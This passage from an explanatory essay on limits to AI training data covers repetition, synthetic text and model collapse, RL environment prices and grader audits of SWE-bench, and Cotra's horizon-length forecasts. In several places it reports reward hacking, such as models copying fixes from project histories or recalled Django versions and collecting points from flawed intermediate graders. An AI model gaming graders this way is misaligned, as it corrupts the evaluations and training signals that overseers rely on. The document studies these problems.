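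However, both types of model used the usual weight decay of 0.1, and the autoregressive models needed a higher value. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Tuned for the autoregressive model | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Better tuning removed the diffusion model's lead. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the second row doesn't show that diffusion is worse. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) similarly reports that autoregressive models with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay do as well or better. It attributes most of diffusion models' data efficiency to the random hiding of tokens.

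The episode is a reason to be careful with any large data multiple, because a multiple compares two methods and shrinks when somebody improves the weaker one. The baseline in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiments also used a weight decay of 0.1, and correcting that setting accounts for a factor of about 2 in their measured multiple of 3.75.

### Text written by models

Models can also write additional training text, but experiments on whether this helps seem to contradict one another. In some, models trained on the output of earlier models get worse, which researchers call model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when a model trains only on synthetic data, and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. In other experiments, synthetic text improves models.

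A simplified case shows how collapse can happen. Suppose one human document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If the next model trains only on those documents, it may never learn that the disease exists, and no later model can recover it. Over many generations, other rare material disappears in the same way. If every generation also trains on the original human documents, each model can still learn about the disease from them.

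*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models collapsed when each generation's output replaced the human data, but not when it accumulated alongside the human data. Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since they keep their old data. However, avoiding collapse doesn't show that models gain from synthetic text. Kim and colleagues note that the accumulation experiments compared models trained with different amounts of data and compute.

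Their own test of self-distillation was stricter. They trained a model of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of human text, had it generate text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the human and generated text together. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The process added no outside information, so the gain came from using the same text better. One explanation is that the new model combines what it learns from the text with what its teacher learned, like an ensemble of two. Later results fit this explanation, because ensembles of self-distilled models ended up no better than ordinary ensembles.

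Rephrasing human documents lowered the loss further in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), which again used 200 million human tokens and a 300-million-parameter model. The baseline, with well-tuned repetition and weight decay, had a loss of 3.55. An existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopaedia article. Training on the originals and rewrites together lowered the loss to 3.41, a multiple of 1.48, and by then additional rewrites had almost stopped helping. Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the multiple to 1.64. The best method split each document into pieces and inserted machine-written reasoning that led from one piece to the next, which raised the multiple to 1.80.

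Llama had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of its knowledge may have reached the smaller model through the rewrites. The team's main evidence against this explanation is that a student model five times larger gained more from the synthetic text, although it was closer to Llama in ability. That makes it less likely that the gain came only from Llama's knowledge, but a clean test would need a rewriting model trained on the same limited text, which the team considered too expensive. A developer that has used up the world's text would have no model trained on more text to do the rewriting.

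Rephrasing may also help less as datasets grow. Qin and colleagues had a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, paraphrase each document up to 16 times. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases worked better than plain repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for models above about 190 million. From this trend, the researchers expect paraphrasing to become ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above. The amount of text in this comparison grows with the model, which may explain the apparent conflict with the megadocs experiments, where larger students gained more. With the text held fixed, Qin and colleagues' fitted exponents also imply that larger models benefit slightly more from paraphrases. Both results are consistent with rewriting helping most when a model is large relative to the human text available.

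Scarcity may also explain why studies disagree about the best mixture. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested many mixtures of synthetic text and ordinary web text. For rephrased web pages, about 30% synthetic text gave the lowest loss at every scale tested. For machine-written textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale. In the megadocs experiments, the best runs drew 75% to 90% of their training from the synthetic stream, which also contained a copy of each original. Those experiments had only 200 million human tokens, so using less synthetic text would have meant repeating the same pages more often.

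These results make collapse unlikely for a developer who keeps human text in the training mixture and checks the loss on new human text. The risk remains for future human text, because a crawler can't reliably separate it from machine output. Older collections of human text limit the damage, but they contain nothing about later events.

### From small runs to the largest ones

The measured multiples use different baselines, so a reader can't simply multiply them together.

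| Method | Model size | Distinct tokens | Data multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Up to 8.7 billion | 44 billion in the largest run | 3.7 (fitted) | One pass |
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 2.09 | Tuned repetition |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble of five (same paper) | 5 × 1.4 billion | 200 million | 3.75 | Tuned repetition |
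| Hidden words (Xu and colleagues) | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 200 to 400 million | 1.3 (fitted) | Strong weight decay |
| 32 rewrites per document (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 300 million | 200 million | 1.48 | Tuned repetition and weight decay |
| Inserted reasoning (same paper) | 300 million | 200 million | 1.80 | Tuned repetition and weight decay |

The supply estimate already includes repetition, so the relevant figures are those measured against a baseline that repeats its text. For whole recipes, these figures support a multiple of about 2 to 4 in small runs with plenty of compute. The gains from different methods partly add up, but nobody has measured all the methods together at a larger scale. For instance, ensembles of models trained on rewrites had a lower estimated limit than ensembles trained on human text alone.

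If a multiple of 2 to 3.75 applied to the full stock of text, it would cover about 0.9 to 1.6 years of compute growth at fivefold per year. The actual delay to a shortage is harder to state because the same methods use up part of that growth. Multiples of this size are too large for a forecaster to ignore, though they are far from making text unlimited.

It is unknown whether these results hold at the scale of current models. The open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 were trained on roughly 8 to 40 trillion tokens, while most of these experiments used less than 2 billion distinct tokens and the largest used 178 billion. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves, which they call noisy, imply that the multiple stays about the same as data grows. But Qin and colleagues, who used datasets of up to 30 billion tokens, found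 that extra passes and paraphrases lose value as data grows. Determining which trend holds would require controlled runs on several trillion tokens, and companies that have done such runs have little reason to publish them.

The other uncertainty is how much a lower loss improves a model's abilities. Small models with a lower loss do score better on tests. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble in 2025 beat the best model from the standard recipe by 9% on average across three tests of everyday physics and school science. Qin and colleagues found that models with the same loss had the same benchmark performance, however they were trained. But models this small get almost nothing right on harder tests such as mathematics word problems and programming, so the team instead measured how well the models predicted the text of the correct answers. The results can't show whether a model that gains a multiple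 of 3 also gains an ability it would otherwise have lacked.

One experiment comes closer to measuring a skill. Kim and colleagues further trained a finished model of 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2% of a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The team reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. However, the single model used its original developers' settings, and better settings would probably have narrowed the gap. On the smaller dataset, changing the batch size alone had raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%.

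The mathematics result suggests that developers can train a model on a subject with much less text, as long as they have some. The result is less helpful for skills that people rarely write down. Repetition, weight decay and ensembles help a model learn more from existing text, and rewriting that text adds only what the rewriting model already knows.

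## What builders of training environments report

Kourabi and Patel report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that developers have to build most reinforcement learning (RL) tasks from scratch. No archive like Common Crawl exists for counting the supply of these tasks. The evidence comes mostly from people who make and buy them, and from audits of similar tasks in coding benchmarks.

### One environment from end to end

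One task in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified involves a small bug in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a program called Django's login check without a username, Django searched its database anyway. The bug appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The environment is a container, a self-contained package of files and software. It holds Django's code from before the fix and tools for editing and running it. The instruction describes the bug. The grader is a set of automated tests that the model cannot see. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others already pass and should keep passing. Django's developers fixed the bug by making the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

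The model attempts the task many times, and each attempt ends with a proposed change to the code. Suppose 16 out of 64 attempts pass the tests and score 1, while the rest score 0, for an average of 0.25. In the simplest version of a common method, training weights each attempt by its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. This makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely. If all 64 attempts pass or all 64 fail, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

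A spreadsheet environment has the same parts. The setting is a working imitation of Excel, the instruction might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference table. One imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one task because software projects are easy to copy.

### Prices, pass rates and quality

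In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI, half in calls and half in writing. The interviewees worked at start-ups that build environments, at leading AI laboratories and at newer developers such as Cursor. Many of them sell environments, so they gain if buyers believe good ones are scarce and worth a high price. However, a researcher at one of the newer developers confirmed the usual price range for tasks.

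| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | $20,000, rarely |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

The price for Slack comes from a single interviewee. The price for website replicas comes from Kourabi and Patel, who report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these replicas. Exclusive use of an environment costs four to five times as much.

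Interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128. If the pass rate is p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 64 attempts, this chance is 73% at a pass rate of 2% and 6% at a pass rate of 0.1%. At the lower rate, the developer usually pays for 64 attempts and gets no update. A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible. One founder would keep such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

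Tasks also become too easy as models improve. One interviewee suggested discarding a task when its pass rate reaches about 70%. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of new tasks, whereas they can reuse the same text for each new model. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article on American companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories, likewise reports that environments lose value as models advance. This gives suppliers a reason to sell each environment quickly to as many customers as they can.

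Interviewees cared most about resistance to reward hacking. In the Django example, the project's later history contains the fix, so a model that can read this history can copy the answer instead of finding the bug. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, because some models had copied solutions from project histories. A builder can delete the history, but the model may find the solution online or exploit a gap in the tests. One founder said checking for such shortcuts takes "many many iterations". Barber and Denain add that models were hacking rewards less than they had a year earlier, though it was still the interviewees' main concern.

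Builders described quality control as the main limit on growth. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher worried that contractors were having language models do the work for them. Sellers might exaggerate this difficulty, but a researcher at a laboratory also complained that many suppliers use AI to produce website replicas that are too buggy to be useful.

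### What a billion dollars buys

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That amount would buy 5 million tasks at $200 each, or 500,000 at $2,000 each. A thousand website replicas would add only about $20 million.

Training on the tasks also costs money. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the compute cost per task. The three work at Mechanize, a company that builds coding environments. Their calculation was:

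500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 uses of the task = $2,400

The token count was a projection for about a year later. In August 2025 a typical attempt took around 100,000 tokens, which gives $480. The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, and a developer's own costs are lower. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that margin, $2,400 of compute at customer prices would cost the developer about $360.

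| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute at customer prices | Compute at the developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion | $0.18 billion |

Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because the developer could have sold the same computing capacity. This makes sense when capacity is short, and Anthropic says in its filing that demand exceeds its available compute. But the lower figures are the right ones to compare with Anthropic's actual spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $12 billion a year. At the lower figures, training on 5 million tasks would take 15% of that annual amount, and training on 500,000 would take 1.5%. At customer prices, training on 5 million tasks would take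 all of it.

A leading developer therefore has enough money and compute to train on half a million expensive tasks. There are probably enough experts too. If each $2,000 task took an expert 20 hours, half a million tasks would take 10 million hours, or about 5,000 people for a year. Having five reviewers spend two hours each on every task would raise the total by half. Recruiting that many people is possible, but somebody also has to judge whether the experts and reviewers did their work well. This fits the founder's account of where the difficulty lies.

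Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should pay for quality, because a bad task wastes the compute spent on it. How strong this argument is depends on the price of compute. Suppose that half of all $200 tasks are usable and 95% of $2,000 tasks are, and that bad tasks use as much compute as good ones. At $2,400 of compute per task, the cost per usable task is

cheap: ($200 + $2,400) ÷ 0.5 = $5,200

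expensive: ($2,000 + $2,400) ÷ 0.95 = $4,630

so the expensive tasks are the better buy. At $360 of compute the figures are about $1,100 and $2,500, and the cheap tasks win. The two are equal when compute costs $1,800 per task. The calculation assumes that bad tasks do nothing worse than waste compute. If they also teach the model bad habits, quality is worth paying for even when compute is cheap.

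Spending continued to rise in the second half of 2026. Reuters' *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reported in September that annualised revenue at Snorkel AI, which sells datasets and RL environments, had passed $350 million, up from roughly $20 million a year earlier. The company draws on tens of thousands of specialists in fields such as law, medicine and coding. ChinaTalk put American companies' sales of data to Chinese laboratories at roughly half a billion dollars. These figures include data other than environments and do not give a price per task. They show that suppliers can expand quickly when customers pay, which is some evidence against a fixed limit on skilled labour, but it is harder to tell whether quality kept up with revenue.

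### How often graders are wrong

Two audits by OpenAI roughly measure how often graders fail even after experts have checked them. Both covered benchmarks, but the benchmark problems have the same form as the Django task, and Barber and Denain describe them as similar to tasks developers use for training.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad problems from an older benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. For the 2026 audit, it selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The audit covered only hard problems, and flawed tests make a problem look hard, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%.

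The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the sample, was a test that rejected correct solutions unless they were written in a particular way. For example, one problem required a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests imported a new function named `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the instruction, so a model that fixed the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of the sample, the tests checked for work that was not in the instruction. One instruction described a single fault in SymPy, a mathematics program, but the tests came from a code change that fixed three.

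OpenAI's sample also hides the opposite flaw, tests that accept wrong answers. Such tests make a problem easy, and the audit left out the problems that o3 always solved.

The audit of SWE-bench Pro covered more of the benchmark. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as a more difficult and realistic replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks more closely and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The true figure could be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same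 depth.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most about 70%, so the top-scoring model must have passed some. Weak tests may have accepted incomplete work, or the model may have been exposed to the original solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the instructions did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of Django.

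An unfair grader can make a training task look harder than it is. Suppose a model fixes a bug correctly in half of its attempts, but only 4% of those correct fixes use the function name the tests require. The measured pass rate is 2%, which meets the builders' minimum. Training then rewards the model for guessing the name, although many of the failed attempts fixed the bug just as well.

The audited error rates may not carry over to commercial environments. The benchmarks took their tests from pull requests, which are changes programmers propose to a project, and each test was written to check one particular change. A supplier that writes the instruction and the tests together can avoid many mismatches between them. But every problem in SWE-bench Verified had passed review by three engineers, and a $200 task leaves little money for such a review.

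### Generating tasks automatically

Developers can also collect coding tasks without paying an expert for each one. Kourabi and Patel describe the method behind SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 software projects. A filter keeps pull requests that the project accepted, that come with a clear description of the problem, and that add or modify tests. A language model then reads the project's files and writes instructions for installing it. A program runs the tests before and after the original programmer's fix, and accepts the task if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and no other test stops passing. This produced 21,336 Python tasks, just under 5% of the initial pull requests.

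These checks show that one known solution passes, but not that other correct solutions would. The flawed Pylint and SymPy problems would have passed them too, since their tests failed on the old code and passed with the original fix. Automatic checks like these remove tasks that do not run, but they miss the flaws OpenAI found most often in its audit.

SWE-smith, another system that Kourabi and Patel describe, starts with working software and adds bugs. It uses a language model to insert subtle errors, makes mechanical changes such as deleting a loop, undoes past fixes, and combines several small bugs into a larger one. It keeps a bug if it makes at least one existing test fail. Because those tests check things the software could already do, they are less likely to require a function name that the model has never seen. However, the artificial bugs may differ from the mistakes that programmers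 make.

DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, to train its V3.2 model. At the prices reported in Barber and Denain's interviews, that many tasks would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Automation can supply tens of thousands of tasks, at least for repairing code that comes with tests.

The number of tasks does not show how much a model improves on other work. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, only one of them on generated tasks, and compare them on problems from other sources. The broader evidence is less direct. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, and they attribute 18 months of improvement to later training, mainly RL. This suggests that RL on a large mixture of tasks can produce broad gains, but it does not show how much came from generated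 tasks and how much from tasks that experts wrote. Transfer also seems to vary by subject. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks were easy to create but improved a model's other abilities less.

AI can also do some of the quality control. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents and the researcher who checked them found 200 of the 249 broken tasks that the engineers' count would suggest, though the two groups did not always agree on what was wrong. They differed most over tests that accept incomplete work, which engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. A model can exploit these tests by reward hacking, so the agents did worst where mistakes are most likely to damage training. Alex Ratner, chief executive of Snorkel, which sells both human input and automation, told Reuters that useful data would need some human input for the foreseeable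 future, but that suppliers would also need automation to keep up with the data's complexity.

### Rebuilding existing software

Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposes creating much longer tasks by training models to rebuild existing programs. The model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original. The grader can give both programs the same input and compare the results. A simple task might be to rebuild a command-line encryption tool, and a harder one a website or a game.

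Barnett and colleagues made this proposal because of the amount of practice they think RL will need. DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. Its RL stage used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Scaling this up a thousandfold, to the size of a leading pretraining run, would require enough tasks to occupy a person for around 6,000 years, if developers repeated each task as often as DeepSeek did. Barnett and colleagues consider 10,000 years the right order of magnitude, but acknowledge that they have little data on how the requirement will change.

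Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours. At $2,000 each, $1 billion buys 500,000 tasks, which works out to 175 hours per task. If it buys 5 million cheaper tasks instead, the figure is 17.5 hours. Either way, the developer pays about $11 for each hour of human work that the tasks represent. No supplier could pay experts to do the work by hand at that rate. Existing software makes the proposal affordable because somebody has already done the work and paid for it.

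Software-rebuilding tasks are still hard to grade because, according to Barnett and colleagues, writing thorough tests takes a lot of engineering. If the specification leaves out something the original program does, the model will lose marks for not guessing it, as in the SymPy example. A model might also recall parts of a well-known program instead of working them out. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instruction for some SWE-bench Verified problems. Using less familiar or private software would reduce this risk.

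The proposal would increase the number of tasks more than the range of work they cover. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that it would lead to full automation of work, because a model could become an excellent programmer without learning to manage people or make plans in other fields. Even for programming, Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* calls current environments rudimentary. Most do not let a model work with more than two others at once, and the standard connection to Slack lacks search and notifications.

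Outside software, there is often no finished product to compare with. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell datasets, argues that most work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into something a computer can grade. For instance, a recording of a skilled negotiator shows one approach that worked, but not whether a different offer would have failed. Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on collecting data for specific skills. That would pay for 50 million tasks at $2,000 each, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a good result in each one.

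## What a long task can teach a model

A task that takes a long time to finish can teach a model very little, even if its instruction is clear and its grader is fair. A person practising mental arithmetic learns within seconds whether an answer is right, while a manager who reorganises a department may wait a year to find out whether the change helped. If AI systems can learn such work only from full-length attempts, training will need far more compute, and far more long tasks, than progress on short tasks suggests.

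### Horizon length in the biological anchors forecast

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put numbers on this concern. She estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model, meaning one that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × horizon × number of samples

The horizon is the number of seconds of experience needed to produce one learning signal. Experience is measured at human speed, so a second is about the time a person takes to read four words. One way to picture the horizon is as the time someone would have to watch two slightly different versions of a model to tell which is better. A second is enough if the task is predicting the next word, but it might take months if the task is running a research project. The number of samples is K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters and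 K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and earlier experiments.

Moving from one signal a minute to one signal a day multiplies the compute needed by 1,440. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, as Cotra expected, developers need 5.7 years to cover that increase. At the later estimate of 10.7 times a year, they need 3.1 years.

Cotra's own example is a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model with 3 billion parameters, somewhat smaller than the equivalent of a mouse brain:

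10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

(Her printed line has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but her answer matches a count of 3 billion.) At her 2020 prices, this would have cost about $200 million. The last two terms come to 65 billion samples of an hour each, or more than seven million years of play. The formula gives the cost of the compute for that practice, on the assumption that somebody can supply the games.

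Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible for a transformative model. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and divided the range into three parts.

| Horizon | Median length | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1 year | 10^38 |

Cotra argued for long horizons because AI systems learn slowly. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, whereas a human professional needs a few years. GPT-3 read the equivalent of 3,000 years of text. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new jobs or new fields of science about as efficiently as a person. She doubted that researchers could design such a learning method by hand, so training would have to find it by selecting models that are good at learning (meta-learning).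 Evolution selected for learning ability over generations that lasted months or years, so comparing two learners might take about that long.

She presents the comparison with evolution as a starting point. It is a loose comparison because evolution could select only on survival and reproduction, while a developer can give a model a short lesson and test it straight away.

### What Cotra allowed for missing data

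In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra said that transformative AI could arrive after the necessary compute becomes affordable, if developers knew how to train it but lacked the data and environments. In a passage from her report that Holden Karnofsky quotes in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she expected her forecasting model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI for a year as close as 2025, because a few years is little time to build datasets and other infrastructure. She expected it to underestimate the chance for a year as distant as 2075, because researchers would probably have found another route by then.

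Neither passage gives the delay in years. Cotra assumed the two errors roughly cancel and treated the output as a central estimate. She told Filan that adjustments for factors outside the model were considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty inside it, where the compute requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, she also assigned a 10% probability to all her anchors being far too low. That 10% covers a need for more compute but largely leaves out the wait for data once the compute exists.

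Karnofsky worked with Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts that hard-to-get data and environments could greatly delay AI, and that her report essentially does not model them. The report comes closest with its horizon length, since a long horizon means each sample takes a lot of compute. But this treats the difficulty as a need for more compute, which a richer developer can always buy.

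### Bits per attempt

Information theory gives another reason to expect long tasks to teach slowly. If a model passes a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

bits. The result is worth 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.14 bits at 2% and about 0.01 bits at 0.1%. An expected failure tells the model almost nothing. At a 2% pass rate, a success carries 5.6 bits but comes only once in fifty attempts, while each failure carries 0.03.

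At that pass rate, even the 64 attempts that builders allow for a first success carry at most about 9 bits in total.

Pretraining supplies a signal at every token. If a model gave the true next token a probability of one in eight, reading that token provides 3 bits. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of text would provide 300,000 bits, whereas the result of a typical RL attempt of the same length provides at most 1. The philosopher Toby Ord made this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) and estimated that moving from pretraining to RL reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Long attempts reduce the number of results a developer gets for its compute. Later that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added in *RL is even more information inefficient than you thought* that low pass rates also reduce the information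 in each result.

Long tasks tend to use more compute per attempt and have lower pass rates, and both reduce how much a model learns per FLOP. Suppose a day-long task uses 1,440 times as much compute as a one-minute task, and the pass rate falls from 50% to 2%. The model then gets about 10,000 times less information per FLOP. Pass rates fall with length because errors accumulate. A model that completes each step correctly 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts and a 400-step task in only 2%.

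However, the number of bits limits how much a model can learn but is a poor measure of how useful that learning is. Most of the information in web text concerns names, dates and turns of phrase that have no bearing on a given job, while the single bit from a grader shows whether the job was done. A capable model may also need very few bits. If it already knows 64 equally promising approaches to a problem and one of them works, six bits are enough to identify the right one.

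A small training signal helped make DeepSeek-R1 one of the strongest mathematical reasoners of early 2025. Even if the model made 64 attempts at each of its roughly 600,000 mathematics problems and received a full bit from each attempt, the total would be 38 million bits, or less than 5 megabytes.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Cotra's formula gave 65 billion samples for a model with 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek's R1 is far larger, but on the generous assumption above it made 38 million attempts, about 1,700 times fewer. Solving mathematics problems is easier than learning any new game at human speed. But R1 also began RL with most of the relevant knowledge, whereas the formula assumes that the model learns the whole ability at the long horizon.

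In 2020, Cotra described the view that learning to predict text would account for nearly all the cost of training, because it builds concepts that a model can then apply to other skills with little extra practice. She was at first more sympathetic to the view that long practice would account for most of the cost, but ended up very uncertain.

A developer can afford long attempts if a model needs only thousands of them. A year of reading is about 100 million tokens by Cotra's conversion, so 64 attempts of that length at one task would use 6.4 billion tokens. That would cost a customer $96,000 at $15 per million tokens, or the developer about $14,000 if its own cost is 15% of the customer price. At 64 attempts each, a thousand tasks would cost the developer $14 million in compute, and a million would cost $14 billion. These figures leave out the cost of building the tasks and the extra computation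 that very long attempts require.

They also assume that the model can work faster than a person. Cotra expected long-horizon training to run the model at thousands of steps per second, with humans providing only a tiny share of the feedback. A model can write a year's worth of software in much less than a year, but it can't make a customer decide sooner whether to renew a contract. If each attempt takes a month to produce a result, a developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel but can update the model on their results only twelve times a year.

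### Getting signals before the end

Developers can also shorten the horizon by scoring parts of a task. If a grader checks a day-long programming job every half hour, the model can receive up to 48 bits instead of one, and the effective horizon falls from a day to half an hour. Cotra compares this to how children brush their teeth for their parents' immediate approval, which parents give because of the effects years later.

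Grading a model's intermediate steps works when somebody knows which ones lead to good results. In software, a component that fails its tests is usually a bad sign for the finished program. The program's overall design is harder to score, because a poor design may pass every test for months and then make each new feature slow to add. A flawed intermediate grader also gives the model more chances for reward hacking, since it can collect points at each checkpoint without getting closer to the goal.

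Written feedback can carry more information than a score. A reviewer who writes "the login check fails when the username is missing" tells the model where the fault is, which a failing grade does not. At 3 bits a token, a 300-token review would contain up to 900 bits. Barber and Denain report some interest in tools that let researchers inspect a model's attempts and change them to provide feedback. They also found growing use of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates one good attempt and learns from every step of it. An interviewee said this is practical when good attempts are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. Using it for a month-long job still requires somebody to produce a good attempt.

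People get much of their skill from such feedback while they work, but current models retain little of it afterwards. This is Dwarkesh Patel's main reason for expecting later dates in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods but finds this one plausible. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he says continual learning and data efficiency seem the two limitations most likely to matter. He would not be surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level, but he also thinks AI could plausibly reach that level within a few years.

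### How much of the practice must be long

Even if some skills require long practice, the total amount of training depends on how much they require. Cotra's simple model groups skills into levels by length, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), with each level ten times longer than the one before. A share q of the training samples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next level, and so on. A high q means short practice carries over well, so few long samples are needed. Cotra calculated the average horizon for q values of 20% and 80%, and the same calculation gives the other two rows.

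| Share q | Average horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 25 days |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 9 seconds |

Raising the assumed value from 50% to 90% cuts the cost of training by a factor of more than 200,000. No other assumption about long tasks has such a large effect, and in 2020 there was almost no evidence about it. If instead a fixed 1% of samples had to last a year, the average horizon would be at least 3.7 days, however short the other samples were.

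OpenAI Five, a system that played the team game Dota, shows one way short practice can be enough. A typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra attributes this to its excellent fast combat, which made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

Similarly, in the earlier example of accumulating errors, if practice on short tasks raises the success rate of each step from 99% to 99.9%, the model completes the 400-step task in 67% of attempts instead of 2%, even though it has never practised a task that long. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the long task consists only of familiar steps. It does not apply when the hard part is choosing the steps, or noticing after a week that the plan was wrong.

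Astral Codex Ten doubts that human-level AI needs horizons of years. Most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do, and an AI laboratory can do valuable work even if its average employee stays for less than a year. This makes the long-horizon estimate of 10^38 FLOP less plausible. However, some tasks still take weeks or months, and the formula gives a large compute requirement for them if practice must last as long as the task.

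### Evidence from reinforcement learning and METR's horizons

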